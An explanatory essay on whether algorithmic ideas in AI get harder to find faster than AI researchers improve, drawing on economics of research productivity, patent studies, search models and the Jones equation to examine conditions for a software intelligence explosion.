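# Do algorithmic ideas in AI get harder to find faster than AI researchers improve?

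## What does it mean for algorithmic ideas to get harder to find?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the discovery of methods that reach a given level of ability with less computation, or more ability with the same computation. Researchers have made such discoveries steadily for more than a decade, and AI systems now do a growing part of the research. People tend to take the easy ideas first, so each discovery may leave harder ones to find. But each discovery also improves the AI systems that do research, by making them more capable or reducing the computation they need. Economists, computer scientists and forecasters disagree about which effect is stronger.

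### Training a model, and what makes the result better

A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, developers run a program that feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this over trillions of words. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the program reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Researchers call the amount of arithmetic all this takes "compute".

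Developers can get a better model by using more compute. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3, which was basically a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-3 could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 produced mostly nonsense. Developers can also use more or better data, for instance by filtering out junk web pages or having one model write training data for another. Finally, they can find a better algorithm, such as a new internal structure for the model or a new rule for updating its parameters. The standard example is the move from the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, which takes in a whole passage at once.

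In practice, improvements in data and algorithms are hard to separate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, counts both as "software progress" because both reduce the compute a developer needs. But a field could run out of good text while clever training methods remained undiscovered, or the reverse.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how good training methods are, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a developer needs 100 units of compute to train a model that scores 70% on an exam, and a year later a new training method gets the same score with 50 units. Algorithmic efficiency has doubled. If the developer uses 100 units with the new method, she gets a model that would have needed 200 units under the old one. Those 200 units are her effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied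 by algorithmic efficiency. If she also doubles her number of chips, her effective compute rises to 400 units.

Because the factors multiply, modest gains in each produce a large gain overall. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), combines yearly growth of 1.5 times in computing power per dollar, 2.5 times in spending on hardware and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency to get roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. The algorithmic figure is a rough estimate. In the invented example, the new method saves half the compute at every size of training run. But Epoch AI points out that some methods save little on small runs and a great deal on large ones, so for those methods a statement like "efficiency has doubled" holds only at a particular scale.

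### The idea tree

Holden Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, argues that innovators are more like miners than conjurers, because the ideas are there to be found and if one person had missed an idea, someone else might have found something similar. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a similar view by treating possible improvements to an algorithm as apples at different heights on a tree, picked by a human and a robot. The robot is cheap and fast, but it can only get to the lower branches, and once it has stripped them, more picking yields almost nothing. A picker's reach is the greatest height at which it can find any apples.

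The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time, includes ideas that range from easy to hard to find. One easy idea was to lower a single numerical setting from 30 to 15. A harder one was Muon, a new rule for updating parameters, which came out of original research and cut the training time by 21%. Developers have since used Muon on far larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

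Calling an idea "deep" can mean that it takes a lot of skill to find, even if everything it builds on is already in print, or that it depends on earlier discoveries. For example, another speedrun record applied a pattern of connections from a 2015 image-processing network to the layers of a transformer, a design from 2017. Even a brilliant researcher could not have set that record in 2014. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?* describes a related burden of knowledge. As the world solves more problems, a newcomer has to learn more before solving the next one.

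The remedy depends on which kind of depth an idea has. If an idea only needs skill, a capable enough researcher can find it right away. If it depends on other ideas, it has to wait until somebody has found those, and even a brilliant researcher can only get through the intermediate steps faster. But dependence also means that a discovery can bring new ideas within reach. Later speedrun entrants, for example, kept building on the connection pattern from 2015. So although each idea can be found only once, the stock of ideas within reach doesn't necessarily shrink with each discovery. Cunningham and Shetty leave this effect out of their model, though they acknowledge that human discoveries make room for AI agents to discover more.

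### Harder does not have to mean slower

Ideas get harder to find when each further proportional improvement takes more research effort than the one before. Improvement is measured proportionally because halving the compute a task needs doubles what a fixed stock of chips can do, whether the cut is from 100 units to 50 or from 50 to 25. Economists call the rise in required effort the fishing-out effect, after a pond where each catch makes the next one slower. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* states that the more progress has accumulated, the more effort it takes to keep up the same rate. Idea difficulty is how steeply the required effort rises.

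Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 10 researcher-years, the second 20 and the third 40. A team that stays at ten people will need one year, then two, then four, while a team that grows from ten to twenty to forty will need one year each time. Each doubling takes both teams twice as many researcher-years as the last, but someone who saw only the growing team's steady efficiency gains might conclude that good ideas were as plentiful as ever.

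Karnofsky summarises the usual finding as exponential growth in the number of researchers without matching growth in various measures of what they achieve. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) describes the conventional theory, in which ideas get harder to find but progress continues as long as society adds enough resources to make up for the added difficulty. A record of progress alone therefore cannot show whether ideas are getting harder to find. That also requires a record of research effort, which for AI is much harder to get than a record of progress.

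Crowding is a separate problem that is easy to mistake for fishing out. If a laboratory suddenly doubles its staff, its progress will usually less than double, because people duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the economists' term for this, the stepping-on-toes effect, and its strength is called the parallel penalty. Fishing out depends on how much people have already discovered, whereas crowding depends on how many people are working at the same time, so it can occur even in a completely new field. In the example above, crowding means that a team of twenty would do somewhat less than twenty people's worth of research in a year, so the team would have to grow a bit faster than the difficulty to keep pace.

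### How AI researchers improve

For most of the field's history, more research effort meant more people, but that is changing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that hands a growing share of AI development to AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI-written share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Writing code is only part of research, but to the extent that AI systems do the research, a better algorithm also enlarges the workforce that looks for the next one. Chan and colleagues expect that workforce to become "larger, smarter, and faster".

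It becomes larger because a trained model is a file, and anyone with enough chips can run many copies of it. If a new method halves the compute needed to run one copy, the same chips can run twice as many. This saves inference compute, which is used to run a finished model, whereas algorithmic efficiency, as defined above, concerns training. Eth and Davidson expect training and inference efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates, but a method that reduces training compute does not always reduce inference compute. Ord observes that recent models of AI improving itself have concentrated on increases in the number of copies, and says "labour explosion" is a better name for this than "intelligence explosion" because no individual researcher in these models gets cleverer.

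A researcher who does a month's thinking in a day differs from thirty researchers working for a day, because the fast one can use the result of each step before taking the next. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be? (2025)* treats speed and number of researchers separately. In its scenario, 30 equally able AI systems replace each human researcher at an AI company, and each thinks 30 times as fast as a human, which gives 900 times as much thinking in total. Progress would speed up by much less than 900 times, because the copies would get in one another's way and the chips would still need as long to run each experiment.

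AI researchers can also become more capable. A more capable researcher chooses better experiments, a skill the field calls research taste, and may see ideas that a weaker one would never see. Extra copies and extra speed help researchers find the ideas already within reach sooner, while greater capability brings more ideas within reach. Cunningham and Shetty build their account around this effect of capability: each generation of AI systems finds the ideas it can, stalls, and leaves the harder ones to humans or to its successor. If they are right, we can learn rather little about how much AI researchers will find by counting them.

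The gains from one algorithmic improvement can take all of these forms at once. Forethought cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold rise in effective compute might bring 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. This is an informed guess that nobody has been able to check, but it gives some idea of how uneven the mix could be.

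### The race

The question is whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers get better. Forecasters usually ask it with compute held fixed, and count better data among the software improvements that can continue. Holding data fixed too is a stricter test that isolates the algorithms. Compute will probably keep growing, but holding it fixed shows how far software could improve without new chips. This case matters in practice because, as Chan and colleagues note, a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

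Eth and Davidson use a deliberately crude model to show how progress can speed up or slow down as ideas get harder to find. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers, which together write two papers a month. Whether the next doubling comes faster than the first depends on how many papers it takes.

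| Outcome | Papers for the 1st, 2nd and 3rd doubling | Months for each |
|---|---|---|
| Progress fades | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress holds steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, so that alone doesn't determine whether they get harder faster than researchers improve. The two rates are equal when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before, because the workforce also doubles each time. Economists write the same comparison as an equation, replacing papers with quantities they can try to measure.

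Fading progress can still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which efficiency doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. After a little under a year, the software is still about thirty times as efficient. Steady progress needs an exact balance, which looks unlikely to arise by chance, though they suggest that people might maintain it deliberately by restraining research when it goes too fast and easing the restraints when it goes too slowly. The bottom row is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or physical compute. Much of the literature calls this a software intelligence explosion, after a phrase the mathematician I. J. Good used in 1965. Taken literally, the arithmetic gives infinite progress after eight months. Ord doubts that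 anyone in the field believes this would happen, and the serious disagreement is over how far progress would accelerate before some limit stopped it.

The model assumes that the number of researchers grows but that they never become faster or more capable, do not interfere with one another's work, and need no compute for experiments. Some of these simplifications make acceleration look too easy and others make it look too hard, so the table does not show which row describes the real world.

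Forecasters care because the answer determines whether chips, electricity and money will continue to limit how fast AI advances. Chan and colleagues warn that if research on algorithms can accelerate without more of these, years of advances could arrive within months, faster than institutions could respond. Eth and Davidson add that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware, which would give regulators little information about progress that needed no new hardware.

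## Why would ideas run out, and have they in other fields?

Some older fields have decades of records on both progress and research effort, so they are better than AI for testing whether ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2020) presents the best-known evidence, which covers computer chips, crops, medicine and more than a thousand companies. Most later arguments start from this paper.

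### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If 100 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% in a year, and thirty years later it takes 400 to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. This definition treats every proportional improvement of a given size as one idea, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. To count researchers, they divide spending on research and development by the average earnings of university graduates. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired at that salary, so a less talented researcher on a lower salary counts as less than one.

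The clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That growth of about 35% a year held from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it grew by a factor of 18.

The factor depends on which research one counts. The figure of 18 covers about thirty chip companies and eleven chip-equipment makers. If one counts only the part of each company's research that its patents tie to semiconductors, the factor drops to 8. For Intel alone it is 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so much of that increase comes from Intel growing from a small company into a very large one.

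| What improved | Period | Growth in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 times | 18 times |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23 times | 52 times |
| Corn yields (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 5 times | 12 times |
| Cotton yields (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 1.7 times | none; it rose |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9 times | 5 times |
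| Deaths from heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24 times | 25 times |
| US economy as a whole | 1930s–2000s | 23 times | 41 times |

Where research productivity fell by more than effort grew, as with corn, progress also slowed. The row for the whole economy shows that research productivity fell there too, so inventing new technologies did not make up for the declines in existing ones. Research productivity also fell at more than 85% of the companies sampled.

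Research productivity changed less steadily in cancer research, rising between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling. In 1985 each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 with little more than one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find before they get harder. A young field could therefore show no sign of running out of ideas for a decade.

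Research productivity fell by about 7% a year in chips and about 5% in the economy as a whole, but chips also progressed much faster. Chip density grew by 35% a year, while the productivity of the economy grew by only 1.5%. Relative to the progress made, ideas therefore became harder to find much more slowly in chips. Idea difficulty, which is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate of progress, is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy. These values mean that each doubling of chip density takes about 15% more research than the one before, while each doubling of economic productivity takes more than ten times as much as the one before.

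In Eth and Davidson's model of an AI researcher limited by chips, progress holds steady if each doubling takes twice as much research effort as the last. The multiple is far below two for chips and far above two for the economy. Because fields differ so much in how quickly ideas get harder to find, the finding that they got harder to find nearly everywhere is little help in predicting whether AI researchers will improve fast enough to keep up.

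These estimates also leave out crowding. Bloom and colleagues assume that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, so some of the measured decline may come from duplicated work rather than scarcer ideas. They say that even halving the growth in research effort, which they call an extreme adjustment, would not remove the downward trend. They also mention that established companies may have moved towards "defensive" research, meant to protect their market position, which would lower measured productivity without any shortage of ideas.

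### Scarce ideas or sluggish markets

A 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk argues that ideas are as easy to find as ever, but markets have become worse at putting them to use. If seed companies kept breeding better corn but farmers didn't hear about it or didn't want to risk planting it, yields would stagnate even though research was going well. Bloom and colleagues, who measure yields on real farms, would then record a fall in research productivity. The article points to signs that more productive companies no longer win market share from their rivals as they once did.

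Its main evidence is an early version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which counts patents as ideas and links US patents to Census records on nearly all American companies from 1977 onwards. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their starting level. A 10% increase in a company's research budget was also followed by a larger rise in the patents it filed, about 4.6% in the 2010s compared with about 2.5% in the late 1970s.

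More patents could mean more trivial patents, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthroughs, which are patents whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Asterisk reported three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as in 1977. In the May 2026 version of the paper, breakthroughs per dollar rise sharply around the personal computer and internet boom, then fall, but end above where they started. This looks more like one rich field opening up and maturing than a steady supply of ideas, but it is still not a long decline. Among publicly listed companies, the group Bloom and colleagues studied, ordinary patents per dollar did fall.

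The two teams define "idea" differently, and their findings are less opposed than their titles suggest. In the Census data, research spending nearly tripled while patents per dollar rose by half, which implies that annual patents roughly quadrupled. Yet sales per worker kept growing at about the same rate. Either each patent now contributes proportionally less to growth, which Bloom and colleagues would describe as ideas getting harder to find, or something else is holding growth back.

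Fort and colleagues support the second explanation by showing that companies whose patent collections grow faster still see faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link has if anything become stronger. Growth from causes common to all companies weakened after the early 2000s. But they acknowledge that more research spending predicts more new patents, not necessarily faster growth in the total stock, which counts against this explanation. To grow its stock by 10%, a company with 100 patents has to add 10, while a company with 1,000 has to add 100. The national stock did grow faster over the period, but with almost three times the research spending.

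Asterisk's argument may be right about the American economy, and it weakens the evidence from crops and company sales. But sluggish markets explain little about Moore's law, which is the case most like AI algorithms. The number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on how well the chip sells. Similarly, a training method that halves the compute a laboratory needs does so regardless of market conditions.

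Another dispute is whether to measure progress in percentages or absolute amounts. An OECD book uses the example of crop yields that rise by the same amount every year. If a field yields 100 bushels and gains 1.5 a year, its yield is growing by 1.5%; once it yields 150, the same gain is only 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would see ideas getting harder to find, while others see researchers adding as much grain each year as before. For algorithms, the percentage is the better measure because each doubling of efficiency doubles what the same chips can do.

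The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where one of Fort's co-authors works, argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the way to restore growth is to add researchers, and AI could supply many of them. If the obstacle lies elsewhere, it argues, AI researchers might make many discoveries without making the economy grow much faster. That would matter a great deal for living standards but less for how fast algorithms improve.

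### Why the next idea might cost more

Measurements of past effort don't explain why effort rose, and we need an explanation to guess whether it will keep rising. The simplest account, called fishing out, is that researchers found the easy ideas first. In the standard version, ideas never run out completely. If idea difficulty is 1, a team of fixed size takes efficiency from 1 to 2, then to 3, then to 4, in equal periods. Growth falls from 100% to 50% to 33% per period but never reaches zero. This version describes the slowdown without explaining what causes it.

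In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum suggested that ideas may get harder to find because research resembles drawing numbers at random and keeping the highest. Cunningham, one of the two economists behind the apple-picking model, works through the implications in a draft essay, *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*. If a laboratory tests training recipes at random, the first is the best so far by default, and the second has a one-in-two chance of beating it. The hundredth sets a record only if it is the best of the hundred, and since each is equally likely to be the best, its chance is 1%. In general, the n-th recipe sets a record with probability 1/n. Adding up these chances, the laboratory can expect about three records in its first 10 tests, five in its first 100 and between seven and eight in its first 1,000.

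So records become rare even though the urn never changes and no recipes are used up. They become rare at the same rate for any kind of recipe, as long as there are no ties. How much each record improves on the last depends on the tail of the distribution, or how common extremely good recipes are. The table shows this for three invented cases. In the bounded case, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a thin tail, recipes become rarer by the same factor with each extra point of quality. With a thick tail, they become rarer by the same factor each time quality doubles.

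| Tests so far | Chance that the latest is a record | Average best score: bounded | Thin tail | Thick tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.990 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.9999 | 9.8 | 177 |

In the bounded case, progress nearly stops after a hundred tests. With a thin tail, each tenfold increase in testing adds about 2.3 points to the best score, so even exponentially growing research gains only a constant amount per year. With a thick tail, each tenfold increase multiplies the best score by about 3.2, so exponentially growing research produces exponential progress. It is hard to tell a thick tail from a thin one after only a few hundred tests, because the difference lies in recipes too rare to have turned up yet.

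Purely random search fits the history of chips badly. Chip density grew about five times as fast as research effort. For random draws to produce that growth, their distribution would need a tail so thick that nearly two-thirds of new records were more than ten times better than the previous one. Real chips improved in small, regular steps, which suggests that engineers built each generation on the last. Cunningham also points out that under purely random search, a caveman is as likely to invent the transformer as a software engineer is. Kortum's full model, however, does let existing knowledge improve later draws.

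Benjamin Jones, an economist who studies inventors, argues that research gets harder because researchers have ever more to learn. Bloom and colleagues support this with his finding that inventors have become older at their first patent and that research teams have grown. If a researcher finishes training at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65, she has 35 productive years instead of 40. She also probably knows a narrower field, so she needs more colleagues. This burden of knowledge predicts a slow decline in output per person even if undiscovered ideas are as plentiful as ever, but a few lost years per career could hardly cause an 18-fold fall on their own. The burden can also shrink when a new approach makes old expertise unnecessary. For example, a student today can work on transformers without having mastered the networks they replaced.

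A more hopeful theory starts from the fact that new ideas often combine old ones. If a recipe can include or leave out each of ten ingredients, there are 1,024 possible recipes. With twenty ingredients, there are more than a million. Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that ideas formed by combination multiply so fast that the ability to test them becomes the limit. A laboratory that runs 1,000 tests a day could try every combination of ten ingredients in about a day, but it would need nearly three years for twenty ingredients and nearly 3,000 years for thirty.

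Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, combined this theory with Kortum's in 2023. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, and if the distribution of recipe quality has a thin tail, each doubling adds the same amount to the quality of the best recipe. Quality can therefore grow exponentially if the number of ingredients does, even though outstanding recipes are very rare. This works only if somebody can pick the best recipe out of an astronomical number. According to Cunningham, researchers in this model find more good ideas over time, but each one is more marginal. We would also expect this pattern if Fort and colleagues' rising patent counts and Bloom and colleagues' falling research productivity are both correct.

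### Where thinking saves testing

Researchers don't try every recipe. They guess which ones are promising, and how well they can guess depends on whether the results follow a pattern. Cunningham pictures the possibilities as a landscape in clouds, where the height at any spot is hidden until someone spends resources to check it.

Suppose a numerical setting has 100 possible values, and a researcher wants the one that gives the lowest error. If the error varies randomly from one value to the next, knowing the result at 40 doesn't help predict the result at 41. The researcher can only be sure of the best value by testing all 100, however skilled they are. But if the error follows a parabola, three measurements determine the whole curve, and a researcher who recognises the pattern can calculate the lowest point without testing the other 97 values.

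Cunningham calls the case between these two a rugged landscape, where neighbouring values give similar results but there is no pattern over longer distances. The best guess for an untested value depends only on the nearest tested values on either side. A simple formula makes that guess as well as anyone could, so intelligence beyond what is needed to use the formula is again of little use.

Cunningham's examples of random landscapes include the search for new viruses, and plant breeding in which the breeder only selects the best plants from the last crop. AI would do little for such a breeder, who has to wait for the next harvest. His examples of regular landscapes include protein folding and the search for candidate drugs, where knowledge of many past cases helps to predict a new one. He also puts the optimisation of algorithms in this group. This is his judgement rather than a measurement,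 but it is plausible because algorithms are mathematical objects and mathematics is full of patterns.

The room for improvement probably varies widely across computing. Cunningham quotes a 2021 survey by Sherry and Thompson in which nearly half of all families of algorithms had barely improved, while 14% had improved by orders of magnitude more than computer hardware. Some problems have a proven limit. Methods for sending data over a noisy channel, for instance, are already very close to the limit that Claude Shannon derived, so even much better researchers will gain little more there. Nobody knows where the limit is for training methods.

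Cunningham argues that AI can be useful even where ideas are expensive to test. He attributes the opposite view, that AI will be useful only where tests are cheap, to Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis, both of Google. He disagrees because AI can help researchers choose which ideas to test, as well as lower the cost of each test. Help with choosing is worth most where tests are expensive, as with drug trials or the training of a large model. But AI can provide it only if the results of some tests help predict the results of others, and somebody has to run enough tests to learn the pattern.

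### A field that crowds around its winners

All these theories treat the supply of ideas as given and explain how hard ideas are to find. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that researchers can also shrink the supply by all looking in the same place. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, along with 73,089 peer reviews and the careers of 3.7 million researchers.

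They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each paper's abstract and measured how unevenly each year's papers were spread over those keywords. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all uses. It stayed at about 0.26 through the rise of the web and the first years of deep learning, then rose to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when the transformer was introduced.

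Researchers also moved into AI. Lu and colleagues labelled each researcher's main area in each year and found 918,862 changes of area, 54% of them into AI. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. Reviewers' average confidence in their verdicts fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, perhaps because papers increasingly went to non-experts.

To study whether ideas run out, the team treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun enters the count once at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years, and it is removed after three years below that standard. The count rose after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and rose to a higher level after the transformer. After each rise, it fell below the maximum predicted by a growth curve from ecology, and it fell further below the second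 time. Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle in structural biology. Their explanation is that a bigger breakthrough draws in more of the field's researchers, which uses up the variety of ideas they would have combined to make the next one.

The evidence that attention narrowed is good. It covers seven million abstracts, more than any panel of experts could read, and shows a sharp break in 2017 that remains when the team takes five or fifteen keywords per paper. Chatbots may have made the vocabulary of abstracts more uniform lately, but the narrowing began years before they were in common use.

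The evidence that ideas are running out is much weaker, because counting nouns is a poor way to count ideas. The count gives the same weight to a new way of training models and to the name of a minor dataset. It misses new ideas that have old names, such as "attention", which was an ordinary word long before it became the central mechanism of the transformer. It also leaves out whatever companies keep secret. Most importantly, it doesn't measure how much effort an improvement took. Researchers could write about fewer things every year while algorithmic efficiency kept doubling at its usual rate, or constantly coin new terms while efficiency didn't improve.

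The curves also have problems. Lu and colleagues adjust six numbers to fit each cycle, but the cycle from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly counts, so a close fit there means little. The rule that a noun must recur in the following year distorts the latest cycle. The data come from a December 2025 snapshot, so the newest words have not had a following year in which to recur, and the count will fall at the end regardless of what is happening in the field. The downturn that the team sees in research on large language models occurs in exactly those years. They say that the period since 2022 is too short for a definitive claim.

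Their general point may still be right. If variety matters, a field can make new ideas harder to find by narrowing its research, and could make them easier to find again by pursuing a wider range of approaches. That remedy wouldn't work if ideas were harder to find because the easy ones had already been found.

### Researchers who need no schooling

The burden of knowledge changes most when AI systems do the research. Every human newcomer has to catch up on the field, whereas each copy of a trained model starts with everything the model has learned. Some of the burden remains, because training on a growing literature takes compute and a model still has to read about discoveries made after its training ended. But the developer pays for training once per model, not once per researcher.

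Wide reading also helps with recombination. Human scientists specialise because nobody can learn everything, so the knowledge needed for a good idea may be split between people who never meet. A single model can draw on both fields, which makes it easier to propose combinations, but testing them still takes as much work as in Weitzman's account.

AI does not help in this way with fishing out or a thin tail, because both depend on the ideas that remain, which are the same for any researcher. Suppose AI lets a laboratory test a thousand times as many recipes as before. In the thin-tail example, that adds about 7 points to the best score, and adding another 7 would take another thousandfold increase. With a thick tail, a thousandfold increase would multiply the best score by more than thirty, and in the bounded case it would hardly change the score.

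If the space of ideas has patterns, greater capability helps more than testing more ideas, because a better researcher can see the patterns and skip most of the tests. This is where AI researchers could differ most from past researchers. Bloom and colleagues studied fields in which the number of researchers grew enormously while the human brain stayed the same. They used wages to adjust for differences in talent, but in none of their cases did the typical researcher become much more capable every year.

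Copies of an AI model could crowd around one approach more or less than people do. They share the same training and probably much the same taste, so ten thousand of them left alone might converge on a favourite idea even more than ten thousand people would. But a company can assign its copies to different directions, including unfashionable ones, and they have no careers to protect. Lu and colleagues found that moderately established researchers, at about 32 years on the profession's age scale, were the most likely to move into AI, giving up the work that had earned their standing to follow the field.

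## When do improving researchers outrun harder ideas?

In 1995, Charles Jones published what is now economists' standard equation for weighing research effort against how hard ideas are to find. He meant it to describe technology as a whole, but many forecasts of AI improving itself start from it. Replacing the human researchers in the equation with AI systems gives a simple test of whether progress accelerates or fades.

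### The Jones equation

Applied to AI algorithms, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how much it rises per month. R is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is.

The exponent λ sets the parallel penalty. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and having ten times as many makes it only about four times as fast.

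The last term describes how past discoveries affect new ones, and β is idea difficulty. If β is 0, a team of fixed size raises efficiency by the same percentage every month. If β is 1, it adds only the same absolute amount every month, as in the earlier fishing-out example. The slowdown is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

With β at 0.5, for example, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the growth rate that the same team can achieve.

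Whenever β is above zero, a team of fixed size produces ever slower growth in efficiency. As Ord recounts, Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow exponentially too. For growth to hold steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which happens when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 1.2, efficiency doubles 1.2 times each time the total research done so far doubles.

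Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, so their figure of 0.2 for idea difficulty in chips gives an r of 5, and their figure of 3.4 for the whole economy gives an r of about 0.3. But they measured research effort in money, which pays for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues note that r is lower if only the labour grows, which is the relevant case when the stock of chips is fixed.

### Putting AI in place of the researchers

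Suppose AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips, C. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R = C × A. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

A rise in A now raises the growth rate by enlarging the workforce and lowers it by using up easy ideas. The strength of the first effect is λ, and the strength of the second is β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β (r > 1), holds steady if they are equal (r = 1), and fades if λ is smaller (r < 1). Neither δ nor C affects this condition. A bigger data centre would make every doubling faster, but it couldn't turn fading progress into accelerating progress.

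The idea predates Jones's equation. Ord credits it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers taking over the improvement of chips. Each doubling of chip speed would double the researchers' own speed, so if the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, then half a year, and so on, with speed becoming infinite after four years. Jones's equation adds crowding and harder ideas, which Solomonoff left out, so acceleration is no longer guaranteed.

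The step R = C × A needs justification because A measures training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers depends on inference efficiency, or how efficiently models run. Chan and colleagues consider the two cases separately. If A measures inference efficiency, the workforce grows in proportion to A. If A measures training efficiency, a higher A makes researchers more capable but does not add more of them, so the result holds only if the added capability is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of workers. Chan and colleagues call that assumption "potentially questionable".

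### Ten doublings

Under the equation, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows an invented case in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient, and twenty about a million times.

| r | β | Each doubling compared with the last | The 10th doubling | All 10 doublings | All 20 doublings |
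|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 7% shorter | 0.5 months | 7.5 months | 11 months |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | the same | 1 month | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 11% longer | 2.5 months | 16.7 months | 64 months |

The three cases look similar at first. The slowest takes a little over twice as long as the fastest to complete ten doublings, but nearly six times as long to complete twenty. At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 15 months.

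Values of r closer to 1 are even harder to tell apart early on. Ten doublings take 9.2 months at r = 1.05 and 11.1 months at r = 0.95. Someone timing them in a laboratory might attribute the difference to chance. Yet the equation gives infinite efficiency after a little over four years at r = 1.05, and progress that slows down forever at r = 0.95. The uncertainty in measured values of r is far wider than the gap between these two. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives ranges that extend well to both sides of 1.

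Although r determines whether progress speeds up, how quickly it does so also depends on λ. In an example from Chan and colleagues, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, reaching that speed would take about three years. The λ of 1.40 behind the faster result is odd, because a λ above 1 means that adding researchers makes each of them more productive, the opposite of crowding.

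### Returns that fall near a limit

So far r has stayed constant, but it can't do so indefinitely, because algorithmic efficiency has a limit. No algorithm will ever give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top scientist. Before efficiency reaches its limit, r must fall below 1.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought built this into their scenario of 30 fast AI systems in place of each human researcher. Their model starts with a value of r and subtracts a fixed amount each time software doubles. They choose that amount so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

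They also divide research into thinking and experiments, and give each equal weight. Because the compute for experiments is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies total research input by only 1.4. This halves the effective parallel penalty from 0.6 to 0.3, so progress speeds up or slows down more gently than in the table above. To combine different kinds of improvement, they count software as having doubled whenever it improves by as much as running twice as many copies would achieve.

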